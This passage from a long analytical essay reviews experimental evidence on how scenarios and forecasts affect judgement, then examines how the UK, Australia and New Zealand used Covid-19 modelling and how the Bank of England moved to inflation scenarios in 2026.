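The search algorithms can often describe the failures more simply and accurately by combining several assumptions into one. For example, a water plan might fail whenever total demand, which is population multiplied by use per person, is too high. In two experiments, people preferred such combinations, but mainly when the combined quantities were conceptually similar. Total demand is easy to understand, but a combination of rainfall and interest rates would be hard to explain to a minister even if it predicted failure better.

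Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts, who found scenarios written by people easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a study should cover. The experts thought computer-generated scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for comparing trade-offs and making a choice. These were opinions, and the experts might have made the same decisions with either kind.

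### Transport experts before and after a workshop

Studies with experienced decision makers are rare. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managerial judgement, all with students. They ran their own in workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, and the agencies told them that their advice would be used in real 30-year plans.

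A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each of about 15 investments, such as highways and rail lines, and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert one scenario at random, balancing the groups by type of employer. The experts spent the morning discussing that scenario and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon they saw all the scenarios and heard how the other groups had voted. They answered the original questions again after each session.

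Studying one scenario tended to move people towards the investments that suited it. At the port, the experts changed 71% of their judgements after the morning session. When they changed their judgement of an investment their group had voted useful, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. For investments voted wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% overall. Part of this link arises because the same people cast the votes and answered the questions. Even so, the results suggest that a government planning around a single worst case risks leading its officials to favour whatever suits that future.

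At both the port and the state department, experts who began with the highest level of certainty changed only about 36% of their judgements after one scenario. Scenarios may therefore have the least effect on the people whose views most need challenging, although some of these experts may have been certain for good reason.

After experts at the state department saw all the scenarios, the share of "no" recommendations on the investments rose from 20% to 27%. At the federal agency, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure, with options ranging from specific projects to a general allocation for each type. Support for specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%, while support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

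This agrees with the fishery experiment, since both groups moved towards strategies that would work in more than one future. But the workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect. The questionnaire also described how flexible each option was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for. Phadnis and colleagues tested 351 recommendations as if they were independent, although only 27 people had made them.

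### Conflicting results on confidence

Advocates often claim that scenarios cure overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker tested this in 1993 by asking MBA students to estimate ranges for quantities related to strategic issues they had chosen, such as a profit margin or a market share. After working with scenarios, the students gave wider ranges, which implies they had become less certain.

By contrast, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found that reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts. Their 186 subjects, whom Phadnis and colleagues identify as psychology undergraduates, read one scenario, two or none, and then forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

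The transport experts' confidence in their recommendations hardly changed. At the port, it averaged 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after they had seen every scenario, although they had changed 69% of their judgements in between.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the student experiments conflict because Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group and Schoemaker did not, and because Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The experiments also measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of a range, while Kuhn and Sniezek's main result came from asking people how confident they felt. Kuhn and Sniezek also measured uncertainty, which, unlike confidence, varied with the number and type of scenarios. A student who has thought through several futures may give a wider range and also feel surer that the range is right. An adviser who wants to know whether a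 scenario exercise has made officials less overconfident should therefore ask them for ranges and check these against outcomes, rather than ask how confident they feel.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, used invented data so that they could check forecasts against a known best answer. They gave 68 business students at Bilkent University charts of past weekly demand for six phones and tablets. Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast for every product. Some students also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

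| Forecaster | Average error of central forecast (units) |
|---|---|
| Students with charts only | 16.9 |
| Students with charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Students with charts and strong scenarios | 23.4 |
| Statistical software | 10.7 |

The scenarios made the forecasts worse, which led the students to make worse production decisions. The scenarios also did not reduce the students' overconfidence. The standard deviation of demand was 12.5 units for some products and 25 for others, but the students' answers implied about 5 or 6 for both kinds of product in every group.

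Goodwin and colleagues think that students paid attention to whichever scenario agreed with the latest figure, so if demand had just risen by chance, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain the rise and they discounted the pessimistic one. An official who reads two epidemic scenarios in a week when admissions happen to jump could make the same mistake. But the experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage. Because demand was random, the scenarios contained no useful information, and students could only do worse by taking them into account. A real scenario about a new variant may describe something that past admissions can't show.

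Presenting opposite scenarios together can also distort people's estimates. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people estimated product demand and a stock index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Their estimates depended on whether they had also seen the opposite scenario. Logically, this should have made no difference, because describing a mild winter does not change what would follow from a severe one.

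### Why detailed stories seem likely

A scenario becomes less probable with every detail its author adds, because all the details have to come true together. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule, because a detailed story can seem more typical of the world than a bare event. In one test, they questioned 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes at a forecasting congress in July 1982. According to *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the research, one group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. *Burdensome Details*, a companion essay,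 reports that the analysts gave the more detailed event the higher probability.

A related error arises when people divide a possibility into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, and give the parts too much probability in total. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the resulting book, describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up. When Tetlock asked the simple question, the experts' probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. He then asked them about many specific paths, which combined separatist election wins, referendum results and economic downturns. The probabilities of these paths added up to 158% on average.

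Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes' open-mindedness usually made them the better forecasters, but in this exercise it led them to give probabilities that added up to 209%. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, which discusses the same chapter, adds that foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, and that experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened.

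Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% still leaves them distorted. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance of a break-up and an 80% chance that Canada stays together. After considering the separate paths to each outcome, the expert gives the break-up paths a total of 90% and the others 68%. Dividing both by their sum of 158% gives a 57% chance of a break-up, almost three times the original estimate, though the expert has received no new evidence. According to Collins, foxes who went through this kind of adjustment became no more accurate than hedgehogs.

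Imagining how past events might have turned out differently has a similar effect. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked professional observers of world politics to do this. Many surprised themselves, which is what scenario planners hope for. But the more effort they put into exploring alternatives, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

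Recent work supports the basic effect but suggests it may be smaller than the Canadian exercise implies. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* describes a preregistered repeat of earlier experiments, which had found that people judge an event more or less likely depending on how the wording divides up the possibilities. Most of the original findings held up, but the effects were weaker. The four-box grids used in many scenario exercises could similarly lead readers to give each box about a one in four chance.

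A distorted estimate does not always change a decision. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), breaking down the description of a journey raised people's estimates of its carbon emissions but had no direct effect on whether they would switch from plane to train.

Training may prevent some of these errors. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training before they forecast world events. The 1,593 participants in the first year all had at least a bachelor's degree, and most were American men. Some spent about 45 minutes learning to imagine more futures, draw decision trees and keep the total probability of competing outcomes to 100%. Others learned to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

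Scenario training made forecasts more accurate than no training, but probability training worked better. Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which ran from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. In a question's first week, people who worked alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle weeks the averages were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36, so the benefit of scenario training disappeared for this group. The scenario course also warned against the mistake that Tetlock's experts had made, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that warning from the effect of imagining more futures.

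### How the public reads a single number

Governments also publish forecasts for people who have had no training. In *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested how people in Britain read inflation forecasts. In the first part, 300 members of the public and 75 experts (including economics students, journalists and central bank staff) looked at charts of invented economies. Some charts showed only a central forecast. Others also showed uncertainty, for example with a range or a fan chart, which surrounds the central line with shaded bands for less likely outcomes.

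Both the public and the experts found the single line easiest to understand, but it misled much of the public. The line contains no information about uncertainty, so the right answer when asked how much uncertainty it showed was "can't tell". Half the public gave this answer, and the other half thought there was little uncertainty. When the researchers asked how likely inflation was to be within a certain range, more than three-quarters of the public gave a specific probability, though the line gave no basis for one. Nearly all the experts recognised that they couldn't tell. With a fan chart, the share of the public who answered correctly was 50 percentage points higher. People could read the central forecast equally well from every type of chart.

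The second part tested what happens when a forecast turns out wrong. Participants from a representative British sample saw twelve years of inflation figures and forecast the next three years. They then saw the central bank's forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart. Next they saw a first-year outcome that differed from the bank's forecast, and finally the bank's updated forecast. They could revise their own forecasts at each stage. The paper reports a sample of 1,600 people, but each person completed two rounds and the main analysis has only 1,598 observations, so the number of people may have been closer to 800.

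| Stage | Participants within half a percentage point of the bank's forecast for the third year |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the bank's forecast | 65% |
| After seeing it | 90% |
| After the first-year forecast missed | 65% |
| After the bank's updated forecast | 84% |

After a single miss, the bank's forecast lost the influence it had gained. At first, people who saw a single line stayed slightly closer to the bank's forecast than those who saw a fan chart, by about 0.03 percentage points. After a large, unexpected rise took inflation away from the bank's forecast for the third year, those who had seen the fan chart were closer by about 0.25 points. McMahon and colleagues compare fan charts to an insurance policy for the bank's reputation.

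The comparison is fair, but the protection appeared only after the bank's forecast had missed badly. Averaged over every kind of miss, the two groups did not differ significantly, nor did they after the bank updated its forecast, even among people who had seen the worst misses. In an earlier laboratory experiment, Rholes and Petersen (2021, *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*) found that showing a range of outcomes made people's own forecasts less accurate and reduced the central bank's credibility.

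Fan charts did little to correct the public's overconfidence. McMahon and colleagues asked people for a range that would almost certainly include the true inflation rate. Most gave a range narrower than 1.25 percentage points, the spread of the middle half of past inflation rates. Seeing a fan chart widened the average range by only about 0.07 points. The paper did not test scenarios, so it does not show whether the public would read a set of alternative paths any better.

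### How far students and managers can stand in for ministers

Expertise helps with some of these problems more than others. The experts in McMahon and colleagues' study read the charts much more accurately than the public did, so a finance minister with good advisers is unlikely to treat a single forecast line as certain. But professional analysts judged a detailed story more likely than one part of it alone, and specialists were especially likely to inflate the chances of Canada breaking up. An official with long experience of epidemics could easily make either mistake.

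Ministers also seldom decide alone. In Mellers and colleagues' tournament, untrained people who worked in teams averaged a score of 0.22 in a question's last week, compared with 0.31 for those who worked alone (lower is better). Experiments on individuals may therefore overstate the errors a well-run committee would make. However, these teams had no minister whose view everyone already knew, and they competed only on accuracy.

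Accountability is a more serious difference. The transport experts gave real advice, but nobody would hold them responsible for it. A minister who will face an inquiry if hospitals overflow has a strong personal reason to focus on the worst case, while one facing an election may have an equally strong reason to ignore it. Scenarios that make a student slightly more cautious could affect the first minister more and the second not at all.

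The transport experts also used scenarios only once, while governments may use them every few months. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found that employees at four companies tended to shift towards more intuitive decision-making after scenario planning. If repeated exercises strengthened that habit, officials might respond faster in a crisis or trust a vivid story more readily.

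*An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes a rare case of researchers trying their methods with a minister. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, wanted an independent analysis of the outlook for the region. Lanir, who led a new government research centre at the time, and Kahneman applied formal decision analysis to the question. A trial like this can't measure what a method adds, because nobody can observe what the same minister would have decided without it.

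## How governments used both during Covid-19

Experiments leave out most of the pressures a minister faces in an emergency. The UK has the fullest record of decisions made under such pressure, because the government published its scientific advisers' minutes and papers and a public inquiry later questioned many of the people involved. SPI-M-O, a committee of mostly university researchers, supplied most of the modelling. It reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose chairs, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, passed the advice to ministers.

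### SPI-M-O's three products

*Chapter 5* (2023), the modelling chapter of the UK government's technical report on Covid-19, describes three ways SPI-M-O examined how the pandemic might develop.

| Product | Period covered | Main assumption | Treatment of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-term projections | A few weeks | Current trends continue | Combined statistically |
| Medium-term scenarios | A set period after a policy change | R moves to one of several chosen values on a given date | At least three models combined |
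| Long scenarios | Several weeks to months | Stated policies, behaviour and vaccine effectiveness | Compared but not combined |

The medium-term scenarios helped ministers judge how much more social mixing hospitals could cope with. Modellers could not know how far a relaxation would raise R, the average number of people each case infects, so they modelled several values. As an invented example, suppose that today's infections lead to 200 hospital admissions a day and that each round of infection takes five days. Infections four weeks later would lead to about 340 admissions a day if R were 1.1, 870 if it were 1.3 and 1,940 if it were 1.5. If hospitals can take 1,000 a day, R has to stay below about 1.33. After the relaxation, officials could see which scenario the data followed.

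For the long scenarios, policy officials supplied some of the assumptions, such as the speed of the vaccine rollout. The modellers used their own judgement for others, including vaccine effectiveness when there was no real-world data yet. SPI-M-O's members then examined why their results differed.

The committee's projections of 26 May 2021 suggest why it averaged its short-term projections but not its long-term scenarios. According to the annex, modellers at Imperial College London assumed that two doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine cut the risk of hospital admission or death by 80%, while those at Public Health England and Cambridge assumed 95%. The remaining risk was four times as high in Imperial's model. SPI-M-O noted that new doses would have little effect within four weeks, so the disagreement hardly mattered for the short-term projections, but over several months it could determine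 whether hospitals coped.

SPI-M-O labelled even its short-term projections "not forecasts or predictions" because they left out future changes in policy and behaviour. To turn them into forecasts in October 2020, the modellers would have had to guess whether the ministers reading them were about to order a lockdown. The projections were also volatile when a wave was turning, and could not give the timing or height of a peak.

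Official terminology was not always consistent. The UK government's modelling chapter advises future chief scientists that "modelling is not forecasting", but it also lists "short-term forecasts" among the standard products that academics supplied to the four UK nations.

### Early 2020: one worst case

British emergency planners have relied on reasonable worst-case scenarios since at least the 2009 swine flu pandemic. They reason that a government prepared for the worst that might realistically happen will very probably cope with anything milder. The philosopher Jonathan Birch tested this reasoning against SAGE's minutes and draft papers from the first three months of 2020. In *Science and policy in extremis* (2021), he argues that SAGE's major mistake was to rely too heavily on one set of worst-case assumptions.

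SAGE had adapted those assumptions from the plans for pandemic influenza. It assumed that 80% of the population would catch the virus over about nine weeks and that 1% of those infected would die, which implied about 520,000 excess deaths within three months. SAGE also assumed that restrictions would be imposed only once, typically for 13 to 17 weeks, and that contact tracing would be useless once the virus was spreading widely. In a draft of 4 March, SAGE wrote that there would be no effective vaccine or treatment during the epidemic. It deleted that line two days later, but Birch thinks the assumption continued to guide the strategy.

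On these assumptions, strict measures in spring would only postpone the epidemic. It would return at full force in autumn, when hospitals are busier. The draft papers of early March included a sketch of this, with a low curve in spring and a huge one in autumn. On 5 March SAGE said the science supported isolating people with symptoms and their households, and shielding the vulnerable about two weeks later. A draft of 9 March said that using only some of the available measures "would be ideal".

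The advice changed within days. On 16 March SAGE discussed a paper by Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial, which projected that even with milder measures, demand for critical care would be at least eight times capacity. The paper called suppression "the only viable strategy" and modelled school closures in force for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. SAGE backed national school closures on 18 March, schools closed on 20 March, and the government announced a lockdown on 23 March.

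The delay was harmful because the epidemic was growing faster than in SAGE's worst case. Birch cites later estimates that between 20,000 and 28,000 people in England had caught the virus by 2 March, and 1.9 to 2.3 million by 23 March. Those figures imply that infections doubled about every three to three and a half days, rather than the four to six days assumed in the draft of 4 March. Over three weeks, infections would multiply by between 11 and 38 at SAGE's doubling times, compared with roughly 70 to 115 under the later estimates.

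SAGE's worst case was therefore too optimistic about how many people each case would infect, the quantity that mattered most for timing. SAGE assumed 2.4 at the start of an epidemic, but researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had published a range of 4.7 to 6.6 in February. SAGE also expected surveillance to give 9 to 11 weeks' warning of the peak. To find out how bad things could get, Birch recommends using a scenario that is pessimistic about every assumption.

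Birch's other criticism would apply even to a fully pessimistic scenario. The best policy for the worst case may be the wrong kind of policy for a milder one. Letting the virus spread at a controlled pace may be the least bad choice if no vaccine will ever come, but if one arrives within a year, that choice leads to a great many deaths that suppression would have prevented. Planning for the worst case provides a margin of safety when a government is stocking masks or adding hospital beds, but not when it commits the government to a strategy it may regret.

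A defender of the early strategy could point to the second wave, when the official death toll rose from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 six months later. Birch replies that even this wave was far too small to produce herd immunity, the point at which too few people remain susceptible for an epidemic to grow, so an unsuppressed one would have been much larger. Birch also notes that some philosophers considered the Imperial paper's assumptions too tentative to justify its recommendation, while others have defended it. But Birch adds that reports from Wuhan and Lombardy and several other models also pointed to overwhelmed hospitals.

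The delay may have had another cause. In *Core decision-making and political governance*, Hallett (2025), the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes the modeller John Edmunds as telling the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable". If so, a wider set of scenarios for the virus would not have been enough, because the modellers also needed ministers to tell them which policies were open for discussion.

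Birch accepts that even a government that considers more scenarios cannot find a policy that does well in every possible future. It could regret suppression if a new variant emerged, or regret the alternative if a vaccine arrived. Birch therefore proposes that advisers who recommend a policy should also describe the circumstances in which ministers would regret it. In early March, that would have meant telling ministers that the favoured strategy could lead to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths if a vaccine or good contact tracing became available.

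### Autumn 2020: clear projections, a late decision

By the summer the government needed a new worst-case scenario for the winter. SAGE had agreed one in May, but the Cabinet Office did not use it for planning across government, according to the note published with SPI-M-O's *COVID-19 reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 21 May 2020* (2020). SPI-M-O, SAGE and Cabinet Office officials agreed another version in July.

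In the new version, infections doubled by the end of August and again in the first half of September. Unspecified measures then brought R down to about 1 until the end of October. Birch finds it remarkable that a worst case should include such a prompt and successful government response. With this assumption, infections at the end of October were four times the July level. Six more weeks of doubling every fortnight would have brought them to 32 times that level.

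Ministers also had SPI-M-O's projections, which showed that if nothing changed, daily hospital admissions in England could match or exceed those of the spring. On 20 September, Prime Minister Boris Johnson met scientists who disagreed with the mainstream advice. The next day, SAGE offered a shortlist of five measures, including a short lockdown, closing bars and restaurants, and banning most visits between households. The government adopted only one of the five, advice to work from home, and added weaker measures, such as a limit of 15 guests at weddings.

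Infections kept rising, and on 31 October Johnson announced a second national lockdown. The briefing included draft worst-case scenarios from four modelling groups, and much of the press focused on the most pessimistic, which reached about 4,000 deaths a day. Hallett found that the government had used scenarios to help justify the lockdown to the public, and that modellers were then attacked when events did not match these supposed predictions. Whitty told the Inquiry that the scenarios "were not presented as predictions, but they were often interpreted as predictions".

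The critics were right that the 4,000 figure came from an older model run, whose curve for late October was already well above the actual number of deaths. The lockdown could explain the scenario's error for December, but not its error for the weeks before the lockdown began. The government did not need the 4,000 figure, since the short-term projections of hospital demand were already a strong reason to act.

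Better modelling would probably not have solved the main problem that autumn. BBC News reported that the Inquiry blamed all four UK governments for paying "insufficient attention" to the prospect of a second wave, and said Johnson's indecision had allowed the virus to continue spreading. Birch thinks SAGE also made delay easier by offering a list of options, and that a single clear recommendation would have been harder to evade. But Birch acknowledges that with such advice, unelected scientists would be deciding how much schooling or income to give up to protect health, and ministers could avoid answering for the choice by saying they had followed the science.

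### The 2021 reopening: scenarios checked against data

In February 2021 the government had to decide how to lift England's third lockdown while vaccinating the population. SPI-M-O's members gave ministers long-term scenarios, and several findings held across the models. Vaccination alone would almost certainly not produce herd immunity, so a large wave of infections was likely at some point as restrictions ended. Very high vaccine coverage among older people would be essential before the last restrictions were lifted. The size of the wave would depend on vaccine effectiveness and public behaviour, which no one could yet know.

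Because those two unknowns would become clearer with time, the modellers advised ministers to set the pace by data rather than fixed dates. The government's roadmap of 22 February had four steps at least five weeks apart. This allowed four weeks for the effects of each step to appear in the data and one week's notice of the next. Before each step, SPI-M-O supplied medium-term scenarios with different values of R. Afterwards, officials could compare new hospital figures with the scenarios.

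The arrangement was tested most severely in June, when the Delta variant was spreading. In a summary for SAGE on 9 June, SPI-M-O warned of a further wave that might be much smaller than earlier ones or about as large. On 14 June Johnson postponed the final step from 21 June to 19 July so that more people could get a second dose.

Conservative MPs who wanted a faster reopening attacked the plan and said the modellers were too pessimistic about vaccines. In July more than 100 scientists signed a letter in *The Lancet* that called the full reopening a "dangerous and unethical experiment". Ferguson, whose group had produced some of the scenarios, told the BBC on 18 July that 100,000 cases a day were almost inevitable. This was a forecast, and it was wrong. Reported cases had just peaked at around half that number, and they fell sharply over the next fortnight. The formal projections did better,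 as the Warwick group's review found, though partly because their ranges were wide.

The UK government's modelling chapter calls the roadmap an "excellent example" of well-designed requests leading to useful evidence, and says events confirmed each of the main findings. That is fair, although it is in tension with the chapter's insistence that models cannot predict. The modellers had predicted an exit wave, though not its date or height, and this was enough for ministers to plan for one.

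### Omicron: the missing mild scenario

Omicron reached the UK in late November 2021. It was clearly spreading fast, but its severity was uncertain. Early reports from South Africa suggested milder illness, but South Africa had a much younger population and a different history of infection and vaccination, so British advisers could not assume that illness would also be milder in the UK.

On 11 December modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published scenarios that varied how far Omicron escaped immunity and how well boosters worked. The modellers assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta. In these scenarios, England would have about 25,000 to 75,000 deaths by the end of April without further restrictions. A week later SPI-M-O summarised several groups' results, in which deaths in England peaked at between 600 and 6,000 a day unless the government went beyond the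 "Plan B" measures already in force, which included masks, working from home and Covid passes for large events.

Johnson's cabinet met on 20 December and decided against further restrictions in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened theirs after Christmas. Deaths in England peaked at fewer than 300 a day, below the bottom of SPI-M-O's range. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, more than 30,000 people in the UK died with Covid-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. The London School's range covers a different area and period, but the total suggests England's deaths were near the bottom of that range.

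The public dispute was about the choice of scenarios. On 18 December, Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley, co-chair of SPI-M-O, on Twitter why the modellers had not included a scenario in which Omicron was milder. The bank JP Morgan had made that assumption and found that hospitals would probably cope. Medley replied that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision, and that the committee generally modelled what officials asked it to. Nelson and others concluded that the government had seen only scenarios that supported more restrictions.

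Medley's reply reflects the view behind Kucharski's poker comparison, that a model should help someone choose an action and need not identify the most likely future. Leaving out the mild case does little harm to a hospital planner, because a mild wave requires no extra beds. It matters more to a cabinet deciding whether to impose restrictions at all. Restrictions would do the most needless damage if Omicron were mild, and ministers can't weigh that risk if nobody has modelled it.

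The result did not prove that the cabinet had judged the risk correctly. According to the Inquiry's summary, the consequences "would have been disastrous" if the vaccines had been less effective or Omicron as severe as earlier variants. By 20 December, ministers had some evidence that Omicron was mild, and it turned out to be right. Whether that evidence was strong enough to rely on depended on probabilities, which SPI-M-O's scenarios did not include.

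### What the Inquiry concluded and how the government answered

The first lesson for future emergencies in Hallett's report of November 2025 is to anticipate multiple scenarios. Britain had assumed that being ready for influenza would make it ready for anything. Hallett wants governments to analyse possible emergencies separately and in combination, and to build capabilities useful in several of them. The next virus might, for instance, be far deadlier than Covid-19, or more dangerous to children than to the old.

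According to the same lesson, governments should consider an emergency's short-term and long-term impacts together, and reassess them regularly, to limit the immediate damage and have a way out of restrictions. This advice is about consequences rather than types of model, but it has implications for modelling. A four-week projection can show that hospitals are about to fill up, but not how a lockdown would end, which was the question that dominated SAGE's thinking in early March 2020.

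Hallett's evidence also shows that asking for more scenarios during a crisis can overload modellers. Vallance said that officials often asked questions too detailed for the available evidence, and that SPI-M-O became "overwhelmed by requests to model different and very specific scenarios". Governments therefore have good reason to do much of this work before an emergency, and to have someone screen requests once one starts. Whitty told the Inquiry that an early central clearing house for requests would have helped.

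Vallance wrote in private notes that Johnson struggled to understand doubling times, on which almost every argument for early action depended. SAGE's minutes recorded an agreed view but seldom a level of confidence, and they left out minority opinions. Hallett judged that the consensus approach had worked well on balance, since ministers could not be expected to settle disagreements between experts. She nevertheless asked advisers to state their confidence, explain what is causing the uncertainty, and offer a range of options. She also suggested a short training module on modelling for ministers and officials, to be ready at the start of an emergency.

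The UK government (2026) replied on 25 March 2026 and broadly agreed with the 19 formal recommendations, none of which was specifically about planning for several scenarios. It said it had passed the report's other findings to policy teams, so the reply contains no direct commitment on Hallett's first lesson or on training in modelling.

Several of the promised changes could still help. The government has drafted operational plans for each catastrophic risk, as well as plans for a central taskforce to coordinate data and analysis in a long crisis. A new pandemic strategy, published the same day, commits the health department to developing a set of possible community restrictions, with evidence on their wider effects. If officials finish that work before the next pandemic, modellers should not have to guess which measures ministers would consider. The government tested parts of the new system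 in Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025 and planned to report the lessons in winter 2026.

### Australia and New Zealand

Australia used short-term forecasts and longer-term scenarios for different decisions. From 2020, a group of university and government researchers gave national health officials regular forecasts of cases in each state and estimates of the current rate of spread. In July 2021, federal and state leaders used scenarios from a team led by the Doherty Institute in Melbourne to plan for living with the virus. They agreed to ease restrictions in stages, once 70% and then 80% of people aged 16 and over were fully vaccinated.

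These thresholds gave the public a clear target, but they depended on conditions that were easy to forget. The Doherty team had assumed that some restrictions and effective contact tracing would continue. It had also started its simulated outbreaks with only a few dozen infections, but Sydney was soon reporting hundreds a day. Critics asked whether the plan still applied, and the team reran the model with many more initial infections. It concluded that the thresholds remained sound, though states with large outbreaks would need tighter measures for longer.

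New Zealand moved to its strictest lockdown on 25 March 2020, with about 200 known cases and no deaths. Its modellers had studied the Imperial projections and made their own, and the government chose to eliminate the virus rather than slow it down. In September 2021 the physicist Shaun Hendy's team published a scenario in which about 7,000 people would die in a year if the country opened up with 80% of those aged five and over vaccinated. Much as in Britain, critics treated the figure as a forecast and attacked it, although the team had assumed only limited public health measures.

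In the first two years, both countries had far fewer deaths for their size than the UK. They are surrounded by sea, closed their borders early and had few infections when they acted, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to how they used models. New Zealand's leaders saw much the same frightening projections as the UK's, but had more time to respond.

### What a case history can show about cause

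SAGE had already written on 26 February 2020 that, in the worst case, demand for beds would probably exceed supply well before the peak. The Imperial paper therefore can't have changed the strategy simply by showing that hospitals would be overwhelmed. Birch infers from this that the paper's main contribution was to make long, repeated school closures a serious option. The dated drafts support that reading, but they don't rule out that the size of the shortfall finally persuaded people.

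Records are much weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Birch's account and Edmunds's both fit the minutes of early March, and nobody can test whether a wider set of scenarios or a clearer message from ministers would have changed what happened that month. The reopening of 2021 went better than the decisions of 2020, but by then the UK had vaccines, far more data and a taskforce that knew how to put questions to modellers. Any of these could account for much of the improvement. The official chapter that praises the roadmap was also written by insiders describing their own system.

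Comparing England with the other UK nations, which had tighter rules in December 2021, looks more like an experiment but provides little evidence of what England would have gained from tightening its own. Many people in England cut back on socialising before Christmas without any legal order, so behaviour differed less than the law did. The comparison provides even less evidence of whether England's ministers used the scenarios well.

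Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SAGE's behavioural science group, told the Inquiry that it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions SAGE's advice had affected. Historians of the next emergency would have better evidence of modelling's influence if ministers recorded, when making each decision, which modelled result they relied on and what result would have changed their minds.

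## The Bank of England's switch to scenarios in 2026

The Bank of England already keeps some of the records that historians of the pandemic lack. The nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) vote on the UK's main interest rate, known as Bank Rate, and the Bank publishes their votes, each member's reasons and the projections they considered. In April 2026, with a war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank published three scenarios for inflation and, for the first time since the start of the pandemic, no central projection. It brought the central projection back in July and revised it sharply in November, so researchers can compare the two approaches within a single crisis.

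### The central projection and the fan chart

A central projection is the single path that a forecasting body presents as its main case. The Bank of England's runs about three years ahead. It assumes that interest rates follow the path implied by financial markets, that the government carries out its announced tax and spending plans, and that energy prices follow futures curves, the prices at which traders agree today to buy oil and gas at later dates. The Bank's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) added that most of the committee considered the projection a reasonable baseline if neither persistent inflation nor weak demand became a serious problem.

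The interest-rate assumption is awkward because the committee sets the rate. Suppose the projection assumes the path of interest rates that markets expect, and shows inflation ending the three years at 1.7%, below the Bank's 2% target. Readers may conclude that the committee will probably set rates lower than markets expect. The projection then serves as a hint about policy as well as a description of the economy, and the committee has a reason to adjust it to give the hint it wants. Alan Taylor, a member of the MPC, described this problem in a speech of 23 June 2026. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) calls the Bank's attempts to use the projection for both purposes "an exercise in mental gymnastics".

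Taylor also argued that markets have predicted interest rates very poorly over the past 20 years. One reason is that the market path for rates includes a risk premium, the extra return investors want for bearing uncertainty, so it can be higher than the rates investors expect. In the 2025 projections, this path was high enough to push inflation below target. To bring inflation back to 2%, the projections in effect assumed a recovery in spending that did not happen. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank repeatedly had to lower its projected path for inflation and raise its estimate of spare capacity in the economy.

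The Bank has shown the uncertainty around its central projection with a fan chart since 1996. Out of 100 outcomes, 30 should fall in the darkest band at the centre, 30 in each of the two lighter pairs of bands around it, and 10 outside the fan. The Bank bases the fan's width on the size of its past errors. In an invented example, the central projection for inflation in a year's time is 3%, and past errors at that horizon follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points.

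| Part of the fan | Share of outcomes it should contain | Range for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest band | 30% | 2.5% to 3.5% |
| Darkest band and the pair next to it | 60% | 2.0% to 4.0% |
| Whole fan | 90% | 1.0% to 5.0% |

The line shows what would happen if energy prices followed the futures curve. The width of the fan reflects past errors, some of which arose because energy prices did not follow that curve. The fan is therefore closer to a forecast than the line is, but it cannot show which assumption is most likely to fail, or in which direction. The Bank used to tilt the fan upwards or downwards to show where the committee saw more risk, but it has since stopped doing so.

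### Bernanke's review and the Bank's own evaluation

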